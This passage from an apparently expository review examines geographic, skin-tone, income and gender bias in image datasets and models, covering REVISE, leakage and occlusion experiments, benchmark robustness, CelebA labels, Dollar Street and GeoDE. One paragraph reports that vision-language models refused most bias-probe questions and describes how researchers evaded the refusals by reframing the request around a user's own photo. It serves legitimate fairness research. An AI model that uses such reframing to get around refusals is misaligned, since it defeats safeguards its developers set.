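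For the tag "dish", the classifier was most accurate on images from Eastern Asia. Wang and colleagues looked at the images it had classified correctly and confidently, and found that "dish" usually meant food in the Eastern Asian images but more often meant a plate or a satellite dish in those from elsewhere. A model trained mainly on images from other regions could learn to associate the word with satellite dishes and then do badly on photographs of food.

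The classifier can detect that pictures with the same tag differ between two regions, but it can't identify the cause. The same thing may look different in each region, or people may use the word for different things. The two problems need different solutions. More pictures of weddings from Ethiopia might help a model recognise Ethiopian weddings, but more pictures tagged "dish" would not resolve the word's ambiguity. That requires separate labels for food, plates and antennas.

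Translation can create similar problems. Koochali and colleagues point out that German has two common words for "wall", *Mauer* for an outdoor wall and *Wand* for an indoor one. Searches for the two words return very different pictures. A dataset builder who translated "wall" with only one of them would end up with mostly outdoor or mostly indoor walls.

### Estimating who took the pictures

A country's pictures may all come from tourists, who are likely to photograph different things than residents do. YFCC100M doesn't record whether a photographer was a local, so REVISE uses the language of each picture's tags as a substitute. It identifies the language with a detector called fastText, then calculates the share of each country's pictures with tags in something other than a national language.

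The share of a country's pictures with foreign-language tags is unreliable when the country has few pictures. If a country has three pictures and all have foreign-language tags, the share is 100%, but three pictures are too few to conclude that visitors take most of the pictures there. REVISE therefore uses the lower end of a confidence interval, which is roughly the smallest true share that fits the data reasonably well.

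Wang and colleagues don't specify which of several formulas they used for the interval. A common choice is the Wilson interval, which NIST, the US standards institute, notes is one of two methods that researchers specifically recommend for samples of up to 40. Its lower end is

lower bound = [p + z² ÷ 2n − z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

where p is the share in the sample, n is the number of pictures and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If every picture has foreign-language tags, p is 1 and the formula simplifies to n ÷ (n + z²). For three pictures, this is 3 ÷ 6.84, or 0.44. For 900 out of 1,000, it is

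(0.9 + 0.0019 − 0.0187) ÷ 1.0038 = 0.88

The country with 1,000 pictures now ranks well above the country with three, although its original share was lower. The simplest textbook formula, p − z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), would not have produced this ranking, because it gives a lower bound of 1 for three out of three, as if there were no uncertainty.

| Pictures with foreign-language tags | Share | Wilson lower bound |
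|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 0.44 |
| 4 of 4 | 100% | 0.51 |
| 470 of 1,000 | 47% | 0.44 |
| 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 0.88 |

In the table, a country with three pictures gets the same value as one where locals took slightly more than half of 1,000 pictures, so a low value on REVISE's map can mean either that locals are well represented or that there is hardly any data. Four pictures are enough to raise the lower bound above one half. The formula assumes that each picture is independent, but all four could easily come from the same tourist.

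Wang and colleagues estimate that pictures were taken "predominantly" by visitors in about 47% of the 196 countries in YFCC100M (roughly 92). Many of these are developing countries that also have few pictures for their population. The paper doesn't define what share counts as "predominantly" or state whether the estimate uses the lower bound, so it is hard to tell how much the 47% would change under a slightly different rule.

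### Why language is a weak clue

Many people use a foreign language to describe pictures they took in their own country. Koochali and colleagues found that pictures taken in France, Italy and Japan were described in English more often than in the official language. They suggest this is because local users want people in other countries to find their pictures, and because many English speakers travel. REVISE counts both these local users and the travellers as visitors.

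Suppose locals took 70% of a country's pictures and tagged 40% of those in English, a foreign language there, while visitors tagged all of theirs in foreign languages. Foreign-language tags would then appear on 58% of the pictures (30% from visitors and 28% from locals), and visitors would wrongly appear to have taken most of them.

The method is likely to undercount visitors who share a language with the locals. English is the official language of Sierra Leone, so a British tourist's pictures of Freetown would normally count as local. If visitors took 70% of a country's pictures and half of them wrote in its national language, only 35% of the pictures would have foreign-language tags. The method therefore tends to overestimate the share of visitors in countries like Japan and to underestimate it in many former colonies, including much of Africa.

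The language detector can also make mistakes, especially with short texts. Koochali and colleagues, who used a different detector, found that 31% of the items in YFCC100M had no tags, and they could not identify a language in the tags of another 26%. Their list of users' most common second languages ranks Scots fifth and Latin eighth, which probably reflects the detector's errors more than the languages Flickr's users write in. Wang and colleagues warn that a detector might also report English too often.

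Even if researchers knew everything about the photographers, they would still have to decide who counts as a local. REVISE works by country, so it counts a Parisian on holiday in Marseille as a local, along with anyone else who writes in French. Kariryaa, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Defining and Predicting the Localness of Volunteered Geographic Information*, complain that definitions of a local are usually informal and that nobody had formally validated the existing methods of identifying one.

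The definition matters because visitors' pictures are common everywhere. Hecht and Gergle (2010), in *On the "Localness" of User-Generated Content*, found that just over 45% of Flickr photos were local to the photographer, so a country where visitors took half the pictures would be typical of Flickr.

### Better evidence about visitors

Naggita and colleagues avoided the language problem by comparing each picture's location with the home location the photographer gave on Flickr. In their samples, pictures by foreigners outnumbered pictures by locals by 169% in Sierra Leone, 272% in the Central African Republic and 335% in Djibouti. There were 31% fewer pictures by foreigners than by locals in Switzerland, and 49% fewer in Finland and Cyprus.

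This is much stronger evidence than language that visitors took most of the pictures in some African countries. It isn't perfect, since people can leave their home location blank or forget to update it. The searches may also favour visitors, who are probably more likely than residents to tag a picture with the country's name. But the same searches found more pictures by locals in the three European countries, so the search method alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Most of the images of Cyprus seem to come from people who live there, which suggests that tourism isn't the main reason for its very high number of images per head.

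Wang and colleagues tested whether visitors' pictures look different from those taken by locals. They sorted the YFCC100M pictures into "local", "tourist" and "unknown", using the language and content of the tags, and used visual models to look for differences in appearance. They found no notable differences. Their warning that visitors' pictures could give a stereotypical view of a country is plausible, but this test doesn't support it.

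The result doesn't refute a difference between visitors' and locals' pictures either, because labeling errors would make a real difference look smaller. Suppose 60% of visitors' pictures show landmarks, compared with 20% of locals' pictures, and the method puts 30% of each group in the wrong category. Landmarks would then appear in 48% of the pictures labeled "tourist" and 32% of those labeled "local", so the gap would shrink from 40 percentage points to 16. Repeating the test with photographers' stated home locations would be more informative.

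### Skin tone and region

The 2021 version of REVISE can combine locations with labels of people. Wang and colleagues did this with COCO's skin-tone labels and found that 85.5% of the images of lighter-skinned people with known locations came from North America and Europe, compared with 58.2% for darker-skinned people.

COCO's pictures of darker-skinned people are therefore more widely spread, but most still come from two continents where a small minority of the world's darker-skinned people live. A model trained on COCO would learn little about how darker-skinned people in Africa and South Asia dress, work or travel. Counting the darker-skinned people in the dataset would not reveal this gap.

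Lighter-skinned people outnumber darker-skinned people by about seven to one in COCO overall. If that ratio also holds for the images with known locations, lighter-skinned people still outnumber darker-skinned people by about 2.4 to 1 in the images from the rest of the world. Collecting more images from Africa and South Asia, as Wang and colleagues suggest, would help reduce both the skin-tone and geographic imbalances.

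Location may also explain some of the differences between the surroundings of darker-skinned and lighter-skinned people in COCO. Darker-skinned people appear more often with buses and motorcycles, but they also appear more often in South Asia and Africa, where streets may look different. Even within the United States, 92.7% of the images of darker-skinned people come from urban areas, compared with 84.4% for lighter-skinned people. Comparing people within the same city would help separate the effect of place from the way photographers portray each group.

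### Income and weather

To study income, Wang and colleagues used the New York City images in the driving dataset BDD100K. Because drivers volunteered the videos, the dataset might over-represent the places where certain kinds of driver live or work. The team sorted the city's ZIP codes into ten groups by average income and compared the number of images per square mile. The two richest groups had far more images per square mile than the other eight.

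Richer areas might have more images simply because they have more roads, so the team also calculated images per resident, and a large difference remained. But population isn't an ideal basis for comparison in a driving dataset, because a business district can have heavy traffic and few residents. Images per mile of road, or per vehicle passing through, would be a better test of whether the dataset underrepresents poorer areas.

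Bicycles and pedestrians also appeared more often in richer ZIP codes. This could matter for safety if a system is trained mostly on cyclists in wealthy neighbourhoods. The cause may be closeness to the city centre rather than wealth, but the training images would be uneven either way.

Naggita and colleagues compared their African images with estimates of each area's wealth relative to the rest of its country. In most countries, the most images came from areas of middling wealth and the fewest from the poorest areas. But Madagascar's images often came from poor areas along main roads near national parks, which suggests tourism, and Algeria's often came from rich areas in major cities.

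Analysing weather in the same way as tags, REVISE found that "snowy" images in BDD100K are about 33 times as common in New York City as in Northern California (10% against 0.3%). When a system trained in one place will be used in the other, Wang and colleagues recommend training it further on weather like that of the second place. The ratio also depends on when people recorded the videos, so it doesn't measure how much more often it snows in New York.

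### Finding the missing pictures

Wang and colleagues recommend collecting more images from under-represented countries, preferably from people who live there. Searching Flickr again may not be enough. Naggita and colleagues searched for São Tomé and Príncipe by name and found only 776 geotagged images. About 80% of the images they found for African countries were marked "All Rights Reserved", Flickr's default setting, so dataset builders can't freely reuse them.

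The available pictures also leave out much of daily life, since only about 22% of the African images in the team's sample showed indoor scenes. If these rates apply to Sierra Leone and are independent, about 300 of its 7,303 geotagged images are indoor pictures without that restriction. That is too few to train a system to recognise the contents of Sierra Leonean homes, so someone would have to take new photographs.

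## 2022 to 2026: gender cues outside the person

Most of REVISE's comparisons of women and men rely on objects that somebody has labelled. If labelled objects accounted for all the differences, a dataset builder could correct a skew by discarding images until every object appeared equally often with each gender. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, tried this and found that models trained on the balanced images exaggerated gender as much as before. (The lead author is Tianlu Wang, not the Angelina Wang who led REVISE.)

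### Balancing the labelled objects

Leakage is how often a program can guess the gender label of an image from a list of its objects or activities. The images showed equal numbers of women and men, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. One guessing program learned from the dataset's own object or activity labels. Another learned from the outputs of an ordinary recognition network that was never trained to predict gender.

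Because the network makes mistakes, its outputs aren't directly comparable with correct labels. The researchers therefore flipped correct labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the network's outputs, then measured leakage again. Amplification is the leakage from the network's outputs minus the leakage from these altered labels.

| | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
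|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images of men | 16,225 | 3,078 | 14,199 | 7,342 |
| Training images of women | 6,601 | 3,078 | 10,102 | 7,342 |
| Leakage from correct labels | 67.72% | 53.15% | 68.26% | 53.99% |
| Leakage from the network | 70.46% | 63.22% | 76.93% | 74.83% |
| Leakage from spoiled labels | 60.53% | 52.85% | 56.46% | 53.20% |
| Amplification (points) | 9.93 | 10.37 | 20.47 | 21.63 |

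Balancing removed nearly all the information about gender from the labels, but amplification stayed about the same. Tianlu Wang and colleagues suggest that the network relied on unlabelled cues. Suppose a dataset shows equal numbers of women and men cooking, often with children nearby, and has no label for children. A network could learn to treat children as a sign of cooking. If children appear more often with women in the rest of the dataset, the network will then label too many women as cooking.

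The experiment didn't test this explanation directly, and the comparison has weaknesses. Balancing COCO left only about a quarter of the images, so the network became less accurate. The guessing program received the network's raw score for every object, but only yes-or-no labels from the dataset. Raw scores contain more information, which may account for some of the 10 points. Even so, in the balanced version of imSitu, the labels contain almost no information about gender, yet the program can guess it from the network's outputs three times out of four, so information about gender must be coming from elsewhere in the images.

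### Covering parts of the picture

Meister and colleagues looked for "gender artifacts", their term for visual cues that correlate with the gender label and that a classifier can learn. They altered every image in a dataset in the same way, for instance by covering the person. They then trained a neural network to predict the gender label from the altered images and tested it on new images with the same alteration. An AUC above 50% means that what remains in the picture is related to gender.

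| What the classifier could use | COCO | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 93.4% | 81.1% |
| Whole image with the face covered | 92.0% | 79.8% |
| Person without the background | 92.7% | – |
| Background, with the person's exact shape blacked out | 79.6% | – |
| Background, with a black rectangle over the person | 70.8% | 63.1% |
| Person's outline only | 74.8% | – |
| Position of 17 points on the body | 64.8% | – |
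| Rectangle around the person only | 58.0% | 62.2% |
| Whole image shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels | 59.2% | 63.9% |
| Average colour of the image only | 58.0% | 59.1% |
| List of annotated objects only | 75.4% | 63.3% |

Covering the face makes almost no difference, because hair, clothes and body remain visible. It is more surprising that average colour gives any clue to gender, since it reduces a whole photograph to three numbers, for red, green and blue. Meister's team thinks this happens because many pictures of men show grassy sports fields, while many pictures of women are close-ups of people with lighter skin.

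An AUC of 58% is still weak. If the classifier's scores follow a bell curve in each group, it corresponds to a small effect size of about 0.29. The pattern is too weak to reliably tell women from men by average colour, but a network trained on thousands of images can exploit it.

Pose is another cue. The team resized and centred the body points so that only the pose remained, and the AUC was 58.0%. The poses that the classifier most strongly linked with men tended to be small figures in action, such as people jumping or playing a sport. Those it linked with women tended to be larger figures standing still. (REVISE's figures for who appears larger in COCO disagree.)

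The rows of the table overlap, so they don't divide the cues neatly into person and background. A black rectangle hides the person's appearance but still shows their size and position, which contribute to the 70.8%. The objects that best predicted gender in COCO included ties and handbags, which people wear or carry. A rectangle would often cover these, which may be why a list of objects alone predicts gender better than a view of the whole background.

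Removing a few stereotyped objects wouldn't solve the problem. A classifier given information on only 30 of COCO's 80 objects, chosen at random, reached 66.8%, and one given 10 reached 58.0%.

The best predictors in OpenImages were stranger, including trumpets and bathtubs for men and goats and shotguns for women. Some of these objects are probably rare in the dataset, and a handful of pictures can give a rare object a large weight. Differences of a few points between rows also mean little. Using white instead of black to hide parts of the OpenImages pictures lowered the score for the rectangle alone from 62.2% to 58.7%.

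### The same cues in another dataset

The surplus of men in both datasets doesn't explain the results. When Meister and colleagues repeated the experiments with equal numbers of women and men, the biggest change was 2 points.

Another possibility was that the classifier had picked up associations from ImageNet, on which it was pretrained before the team trained it on gender labels. *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning* (Ranjit, Ray and colleagues, 2023) found that associations from pretraining can persist. To test this possibility, Meister's team tried a network pretrained on PASS, a dataset with no people. With a rectangle over the person, its AUC on COCO was 68.6%, close to the original network's 70.8%.

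The team also trained classifiers on one dataset and tested them on the other, much as Torralba and Efros had done with cars. (The scores within a single dataset differ slightly from those above because they come from a separate set of training runs.)

| Training and test data | Whole image | Rectangle over the person | Rectangle only |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, tested on COCO | 93.4% | 70.7% | 58.3% |
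| COCO, tested on OpenImages | 91.2% | 60.7% | 63.2% |
| OpenImages, tested on OpenImages | 81.2% | 63.3% | 59.7% |
| OpenImages, tested on COCO | 76.4% | 57.9% | 54.4% |

Every score is above 50%, so the datasets share some cues. But with the person covered, the classifier trained on COCO lost about half of its advantage over guessing when tested on OpenImages. Many of the background cues it had learned were therefore specific to COCO. The images in both datasets came from Flickr, so the test can't show whether the shared cues appear in images from other sources.

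The classifier trained on COCO did better on whole OpenImages pictures than the one trained on OpenImages (91.2% against 81.2%). The OpenImages classifier had clearly failed to learn some of the available cues, so the lower scores for OpenImages don't prove that its images are less gendered. Any AUC from this method is a minimum, because a better classifier might find more cues.

### Removing gender from the images

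Some researchers try to make a model fair by hiding gender from it, which is called fairness through blindness. One way is to cover the people in the images. Tianlu Wang's team compared this with adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict gender from the first network's internal representation of an image. The first network is trained to recognise objects while preventing the second from predicting gender correctly.

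On COCO, adversarial training cut amplification from 9.93 to 4.57 points, while the network's average precision fell only from 58.2 to 56.4. Blacking out people's exact shapes cut amplification to 5.96, but average precision fell to 53.8.

Meister and colleagues argue that making a model blind to gender can't work in general. In occlusion experiments, they found gender cues in the objects, the scene and the colours, and much of this information is necessary for a model's task. They also examined a version of adversarial debiasing that blacks out parts of the picture. Of the pixels it removed, 76.8% were in the background and 23.2% were on people. On average, it blacked out about a fifth of the background.

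The 76.8% figure is less striking because most of a typical picture is background. If people fill 15% of the image, the same figures imply that the method removed about 35% of the pixels on people and 20% of those in the background. It would then still be targeting people, as its designers intended.

Tianlu Wang's team blacked out pixels mainly to see what the method was removing, and that version only cut amplification to 8.02 points. The version that worked best cut it to 4.57 by removing gender information inside the network, where there are no pixels to count. Meister's team is right that gender can't be erased from a photograph without losing useful content, but the case study doesn't rule out reducing a model's reliance on gender with a modest loss of accuracy.

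Their own advice is to accept that the images differ and measure a model's results separately for each group. Developers of a model that identifies scenes, for example, could check its accuracy for women and men in each type of scene. This might reveal that it often misidentifies sports fields when the person is a woman, which an overall average would hide.

Measuring results separately for each group requires gender labels only for the test images. Meister's team also mentions training a separate classifier for each group, which is harder to reconcile with their opposition to automatic gender recognition because such a system needs a person's gender to choose a classifier.

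### New people in the same scenes

A third option is to keep the background and change the person in front of it. *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough* (Hirota, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) used an image generator to replace the people in COCO pictures with artificial women and men. Each scene appeared once with a woman and once with a man, so its objects, colours and layout no longer predicted gender, whether or not anyone had labelled them.

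Image generators also reproduce stereotypes, such as dressing women in brighter clothes. The team therefore generated 30 versions for each scene and gender and automatically chose one, favouring images that matched the requested description and had the same objects and similar colours to the original.

Networks were trained on the artificial images and tested on real ones. For one standard network, amplification, measured by leakage, fell from 13.4 to 7.5 points, while average precision barely changed (66.4 to 66.0). Adversarial training reduced amplification further, to 3.3 points, but lowered average precision to 63.3.

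The team also covered the people in the test pictures and had the model predict their gender. After training on the original images, the model predicted one gender 6.3 times as often as the other, but after training on the artificial images the ratio was 1.1. This suggests the model had mostly stopped using the surroundings to guess gender. The remaining leakage of 7.5 points may come from differences in how the generator draws women and men.

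### From a cue to a harm

A cue that a classifier can detect doesn't necessarily harm anyone. Suppose every woman in a dataset stood in front of a blue wall and every man in front of a green one. A classifier could predict gender from the walls with an AUC of 100%, but a program that counts dogs might work equally well on both groups. Meister and colleagues write that a higher AUC doesn't make a dataset less fair, and they don't claim that any particular artifact makes a model perform worse for women or men.

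Evidence of harm has to come from models. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) tests whether a setting alone is enough to produce a stereotyped answer from vision-language models, which take images and text as input and reply in text. The researchers generated 60 pictures for each of 15 occupations, showing faceless or hidden figures at work, and a person discarded any with visible signs of gender. They showed the remaining pictures to four openly available models.

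When asked to describe what the person was doing, three of the models almost never mentioned gender. When the researchers insisted on a one-word guess, "male" or "female", the answers were very different:

| Occupation | Women's share of US workers | "Male" answers, lowest to highest of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% |
| Scientist | 49% | 88–98% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33–58% |
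| Hairdresser | 92% | 88–97% |
| Babysitter | 93% | 72–97% |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 40–73% |

The setting matters, since the models predicted "male" much less often for nurses than for firefighters. But they defaulted to "male" for hairdressers, as annotators seem to do for people they can't identify. If the models had simply repeated the usual link between settings and gender, they would have labeled most of the hairdressers female. A background cue in the training images therefore doesn't necessarily produce a matching stereotype in the model's answers.

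The forced choice is artificial, and the image generator may have drawn some of the figures with a masculine build that the human checker didn't notice. The researchers also compared the models' internal representations of the pictures with words for women and men. Pictures of babysitters were closer to the female words even though the models answered "male", so testing only the answers can miss an association inside the model.

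### Benchmarks with the same problem

Researchers often test models for gender bias by comparing their outputs for photographs of women and men. If the backgrounds also differ, the test can't separate the effect of the person from the effect of, for example, a kitchen behind her. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, measured how much such differences affect results on four popular test sets: COCO-gender, FACET, MIAP and PHASE.

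All four datasets contain gender cues outside the person. A program given only a list of detected objects predicted the gender label with 71% to 81% accuracy. Average brightness was nearly useless for predicting the label in every dataset except PHASE.

They then altered the photographs without changing anyone's apparent gender. They shifted the colours, changed the brightness, blurred the background, or blacked out 10%, 20% or 30% of the objects. For models that answer questions, they asked 81 questions about personality, skills and occupations, such as whether the person is selfish, and calculated

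gap = share of "yes" answers for men − share of "yes" answers for women

For CLIP and similar models, they searched for phrases such as "a photo of a doctor" and measured how far the top 1,000 results departed from equal numbers of women and men. In both cases, they reported the change in the bias score as a percentage of the original score:

Δ = 100 × |original score − score after the change| ÷ |original score|

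Blacking out 10% of the objects changed the score of LLaVA-OneVision, a question-answering model, by 20.1% on average across the four test sets, and the score of one version of CLIP by 16.6%. Slightly blurring the background of the COCO photographs changed LLaVA-OneVision's score by 166%. Changes in brightness usually altered scores by less than 10%.

The largest percentage changes look smaller in absolute terms. LLaVA-OneVision originally answered "yes" 1.13 percentage points more often for women than for men, and after blurring the difference was 3.01 points. The 166% change is therefore less than 2 points, measured against a very small original gap.

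The gap is so small partly because the score combines many questions and can be positive or negative. If a model answers "yes" more often for men as labourers and for women as teachers, the two stereotypes can cancel out. A model with strong stereotypes could therefore score close to zero, and a slight disturbance could then change its score by a large percentage.

Model rankings can also change when objects are hidden. On FACET, blacking out 30% of the objects moved Qwen2-VL from the smallest gap of five models to the second largest. But its gap rose only from 0.65 to 1.10 points, and the three models with the smallest gaps had started within 0.07 points of one another. The result is a good reason to distrust the ranking, but it doesn't show that Qwen2-VL became much more biased.

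The team attributes this to features related to gender distorting the scores. The evidence is moderate. Across the question-answering models, the correlation between how well a feature predicts gender and how much altering it changes the score was 0.31, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. The correlation was 0.54 for CLIP and similar models. Blurring a background or blacking out objects also changes a picture more than a small shift in brightness does, which could explain some of the difference.

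Hirota and colleagues recommend publishing Δ alongside every bias score, and suggest a way to combine them:

combined score = bias × (1 + α × Δ)

Δ is a fraction, and α sets the weight given to stability. They consider a model with a gap of 0.05 and a Δ of 10% more reliably unbiased than one with a gap of 0.03 and a Δ of 50%. But with α at 1, the formula gives 0.055 for the first model and 0.045 for the second, so the second looks better. The first scores better only if α is above 2. Reporting the gap and Δ separately avoids an arbitrary choice of α.

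Many newer models often refuse to answer such questions. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Hirota, Boone and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 refused 49% to 97% of the questions from four earlier tests, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 81% to 100%. The team instead attached a close-up of a face, described it as the user's own photo, and asked for something unrelated, such as a story about an imaginary person. None of the models they checked refused these requests.

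Close-ups contain little background, and the request is unrelated to the picture, so surroundings should affect the result much less. All 20 models still responded differently to women and men. For example, they wrote more often about mechanics for male users and nurses for female users. On a scale from 0 to 100, the bias in stories was 14.5 for GPT-5 and 48.0 for the worst model, InternVL3.5-14B. Even an unbiased model would probably score above 0, because an occupation that appears in only a few stories can look skewed by chance.

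### Different standards for the same label

Annotators can also apply the same label to women and men by different standards, which covering or blurring would not reveal. CelebA, a dataset of 202,599 celebrity photographs, records 40 yes-or-no attributes for each face, including "Attractive" and "Male". *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (Park and He, 2026) examined which other attributes are associated with "Attractive" for each gender.

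They sorted the other 39 attributes into seven groups according to how often they occur together. The largest group includes youth, makeup, jewellery and smiling. Another combines the label "Male" with facial hair, grey hair, a double chin, glasses and neckties. They then assigned each photograph to the group for which it showed the largest share of attributes.

| Share labelled "Attractive" | Women | Men |
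|---|---|---|
| Youth and makeup group | 74.7% | 28.4% |
| Ageing and facial hair group | 5.9% | 9.9% |

The difference between the youth and ageing groups in the table is much larger for women than for men. Women in the ageing group have about a fiftieth of the odds of being called attractive (the chance of getting the label divided by the chance of not getting it) that women in the youth group have. For men, the figure is a little over a quarter. The drop is therefore about 13 times as steep for women, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 28. A simple count would miss this and suggest that the label favours women, because they were more likely than men to be called attractive in six of the seven groups.

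The interval is wide because the ageing group has very few women. The published standard error implies about 119, of whom 7 are labelled "Attractive". The comparison is also uneven, because every man matches one of the group's 14 attributes just by being labelled "Male", so a woman needs more of the others to qualify. Park and He found a similar pattern when they repeated the analysis without using "Male" to form the groups, but they acknowledge that this doesn't make the women and men in the group comparable. They present the result as consistent with a double standard, not as proof that annotators would judge two similar faces differently.

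Models can learn these patterns from the labels. Park and He trained separate models to predict "Attractive" for women and for men from the other attributes. The label "Chubby" lowered the prediction for women but had little effect or slightly raised it for men, while "Smiling" generally raised it for women and lowered it for men. Measuring accuracy by gender, as Meister's team recommends, would not reveal this problem, because a model that perfectly copied the annotators' double standard would score 100% for both groups.

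## 2022 to 2025: photographs collected region by region

REVISE measures geographic bias by counting where a dataset's images come from. Researchers can also detect it by testing models trained on ordinary datasets on photographs from many places and comparing their accuracy in each. This works even when the training images have no location data or a company keeps them private. But the test photographs should be alike in everything except place. If the African pictures are darker than the European ones, a model may do worse on them because of the lighting rather than because its training data included few African homes.

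### The limits of searching Flickr

*Flickr Africa* found few photographs of much of the continent on Flickr, which would be the cheapest source of test photographs. Naggita and colleagues searched for all 54 African countries and collected pictures from 2004 to 2022. South Africa had 128,294 pictures with coordinates and Egypt had 105,996, but Equatorial Guinea had only 1,293. Only 5% of the pictures with coordinates returned by a search for "Chad" were from Chad, while 55% were from the United States.

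Waiting for more uploads may not help, because in most of the countries the number of pictures peaked between 2010 and 2014 and was much lower by 2020 to 2022. The pandemic may explain part of the fall.

Paid workers labelled 16,000 pictures from four African and four European countries. The shares showing nature were almost identical (64% and 63%), although the team had expected more nature in the African pictures because visitors take so many of them. The shares taken indoors were also almost identical (22% and 21%), so the shortage of indoor pictures is a feature of Flickr in general. The shortage matters more where there are few pictures. At those rates, Switzerland has about 27,000 geotagged indoor pictures and Sierra Leone, with a similar population, has about 1,600.

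The full collection also changes the earlier comparison of locals and visitors, which used samples of 2,000 pictures per country. Foreigners outnumbered locals by 39% in Switzerland and 329% in Sierra Leone, for foreign shares of about 58% and 81% respectively. The contrast between the two countries remains, but foreign photographers can also be the majority outside Africa.

### Dollar Street

Dollar Street avoids the problem by sending photographers to people's homes. DeVries and colleagues used an early version with 264 homes. In *The Dollar Street Dataset*, Gaviria Rojas, Diamos and colleagues describe the 2022 release, which has 38,479 images from 404 homes in 63 countries, sorted into 289 topics such as "stove" and "toothbrush".

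Gapminder, a Swedish foundation, used household surveys to decide which kinds of families to look for. Photographers spent up to a day in each home, often with a local helper who asked about the family's consumption. Families signed a consent form and received no payment, though photographers could give a small present such as a family portrait. Some homes had no internet access. Monthly income, measured as consumption per adult, ranged from $26.99 to $19,671.

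The collection covers many places but isn't balanced between them. India has 4,704 images and Canada 45. Asia has 17,080 in total, more than twice as many as Africa, America or Europe. (The paper's table of regions gives this total to America, but its counts for individual countries show that the two rows are swapped.)

To test models, Gaviria Rojas and colleagues matched 96 topics to ImageNet categories, which left 21,536 images. They measured the top-5 accuracy of seven models trained on ImageNet, which is the share of images for which one of a model's top five predictions is correct.

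| Monthly income | Average top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|
| $27–200 | 18.0% |
| $200–684 | 34.1% |
| $685–1,997 | 44.7% |
| $1,998–19,671 | 57.4% |

The gap between the richest and poorest groups is 39 percentage points, far larger than the gap of about 10% that DeVries's team found in commercial services. Stricter scoring may explain some of this, because a guess here had to match a particular ImageNet category, whereas DeVries's annotators accepted any guess that fitted the picture. Dollar Street also labels objects by purpose, which lowers the scores for poor homes because a photograph of a hand can carry the label "toothbrush" if the family cleans its teeth by hand.

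The team also trained one network further on part of Dollar Street. Its accuracy rose to an average of 75.0% and was similar in all four income groups. All the photographs from a given family went into either the training or the test images, so the network couldn't succeed by recognising a kitchen it had already seen. However, it could have learned Dollar Street's labelling habits as well as the appearance of unfamiliar objects, and the result doesn't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

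### GeoDE

GeoDE (Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues, 2023) is closer to a balanced test. The team, which included Olga Russakovsky, who also worked on REVISE, paid more than 4,500 people through the crowdsourcing company Appen to photograph things around them. They collected 61,940 images of 40 kinds of object, spread roughly evenly over six regions. The images cost $1.08 each, or about $67,000 in total, not counting the researchers' time.

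The instructions limited differences in photographic style. Each picture had to be new, sharp and well lit, without filters. The object had to be in the foreground, with nothing in front of it, and fill at least 25% of the image. Appen's staff checked every submission.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested two models. One used a network trained on pictures without people, with a final layer trained on ImageNet images of the same 40 objects. The other was CLIP, which chose the best match from text descriptions of those objects. The table also includes a version of the first model for which the team replaced most of the training images with GeoDE pictures, keeping the total the same.

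| Region | ImageNet | ImageNet and GeoDE | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 69.9% | 90.0% | 85.8% |
| Americas | 68.6% | 89.1% | 84.4% |
| West Asia | 69.4% | 88.2% | 84.0% |
| Southeast Asia | 67.3% | 86.5% | 81.9% |
| East Asia | 63.3% | 86.4% | 79.9% |
| Africa | 62.7% | 86.7% | 78.7% |

The gap between Europe and Africa is about 7 points for both models trained without GeoDE, but it can be much larger for individual objects. CLIP recognised 88% of European fences but 60% of African ones, and 95% of stoves in the Americas but 67% of those in East Asia. It also tended to mistake Asian houses for religious buildings.

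To check whether these differences were due to chance, the team divided each object's images into six random groups 500 times and recorded how much accuracy varied between groups. For 31 of the 40 objects, accuracy varied more across the real regions than it normally did across the random groups. This held for 21 objects after a stricter correction for testing 40 at once.

The team looked for objects that vary between regions, so the average gap doesn't apply to objects in general. To find candidates, they trained models on photographs from every region but one and noted which tags the models did badly on in the region left out. GeoDE's main countries in the Americas are Argentina, Colombia and Mexico. It has few or no pictures from the United States, so it can't compare other places with the country that supplies the most images to many training datasets.

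### Objects, backgrounds and photographic style

Photographs taken under shared instructions still differ, so Ramaswamy's team also tried to separate the effect of place from the effect of style. They replaced some ImageNet training images with the same number of GeoDE images from one region, such as Africa, and measured the improvement on test images from that region and from Europe. Training on African images can improve results on European images by teaching the model GeoDE's style, or what a chair generally looks like. Any improvement on African images beyond that suggests that the model learned something specific to Africa.

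Accuracy rose in both regions, but more in the one that supplied the extra images. Style therefore explains some of the improvement but probably not all of it. The comparison is imperfect because accuracy in Europe started higher and had less room to rise.

In *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023) asked ten annotators how each of about 14,000 Dollar Street images differed from three typical examples of the same object. The annotators chose from 16 factors, including shape, texture, background, pose, lighting and whether something hid part of the object.

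Texture differed most between rich and poor homes. Annotators marked it as distinctive in 10.2% of low-income images and 2.0% of high-income ones. To connect the factors with a model's mistakes, Gustafson and colleagues calculated

error ratio = [P(factor, given a mistake) − P(factor)] ÷ P(factor)

where P(factor) is the share of images with that factor. A ratio of 0 means that the factor is as common among the mistakes as among all images. For CLIP, the ratio was 0.88 for texture, so distinctive textures were 1.88 times as common among its mistakes. Partly hidden objects (0.76) and objects that appeared unusually small (0.73) came next.

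The cause also depended on the object. Among African images, mistakes were most strongly associated with texture for sofas, shape for shaving equipment, and background for bathrooms and showers. Studio photographs of African sofas might therefore help a model recognise sofas, but photographs of showers would need to include their real surroundings.

These associations don't prove that texture causes the mistakes, because poor homes have more objects with distinctive textures and CLIP also does worse on pictures from poor homes for other reasons. The way the team chose typical examples is also circular. They selected images that another network had recognised with the most confidence, so annotators were often describing how a picture differed from one that a model recognises easily.

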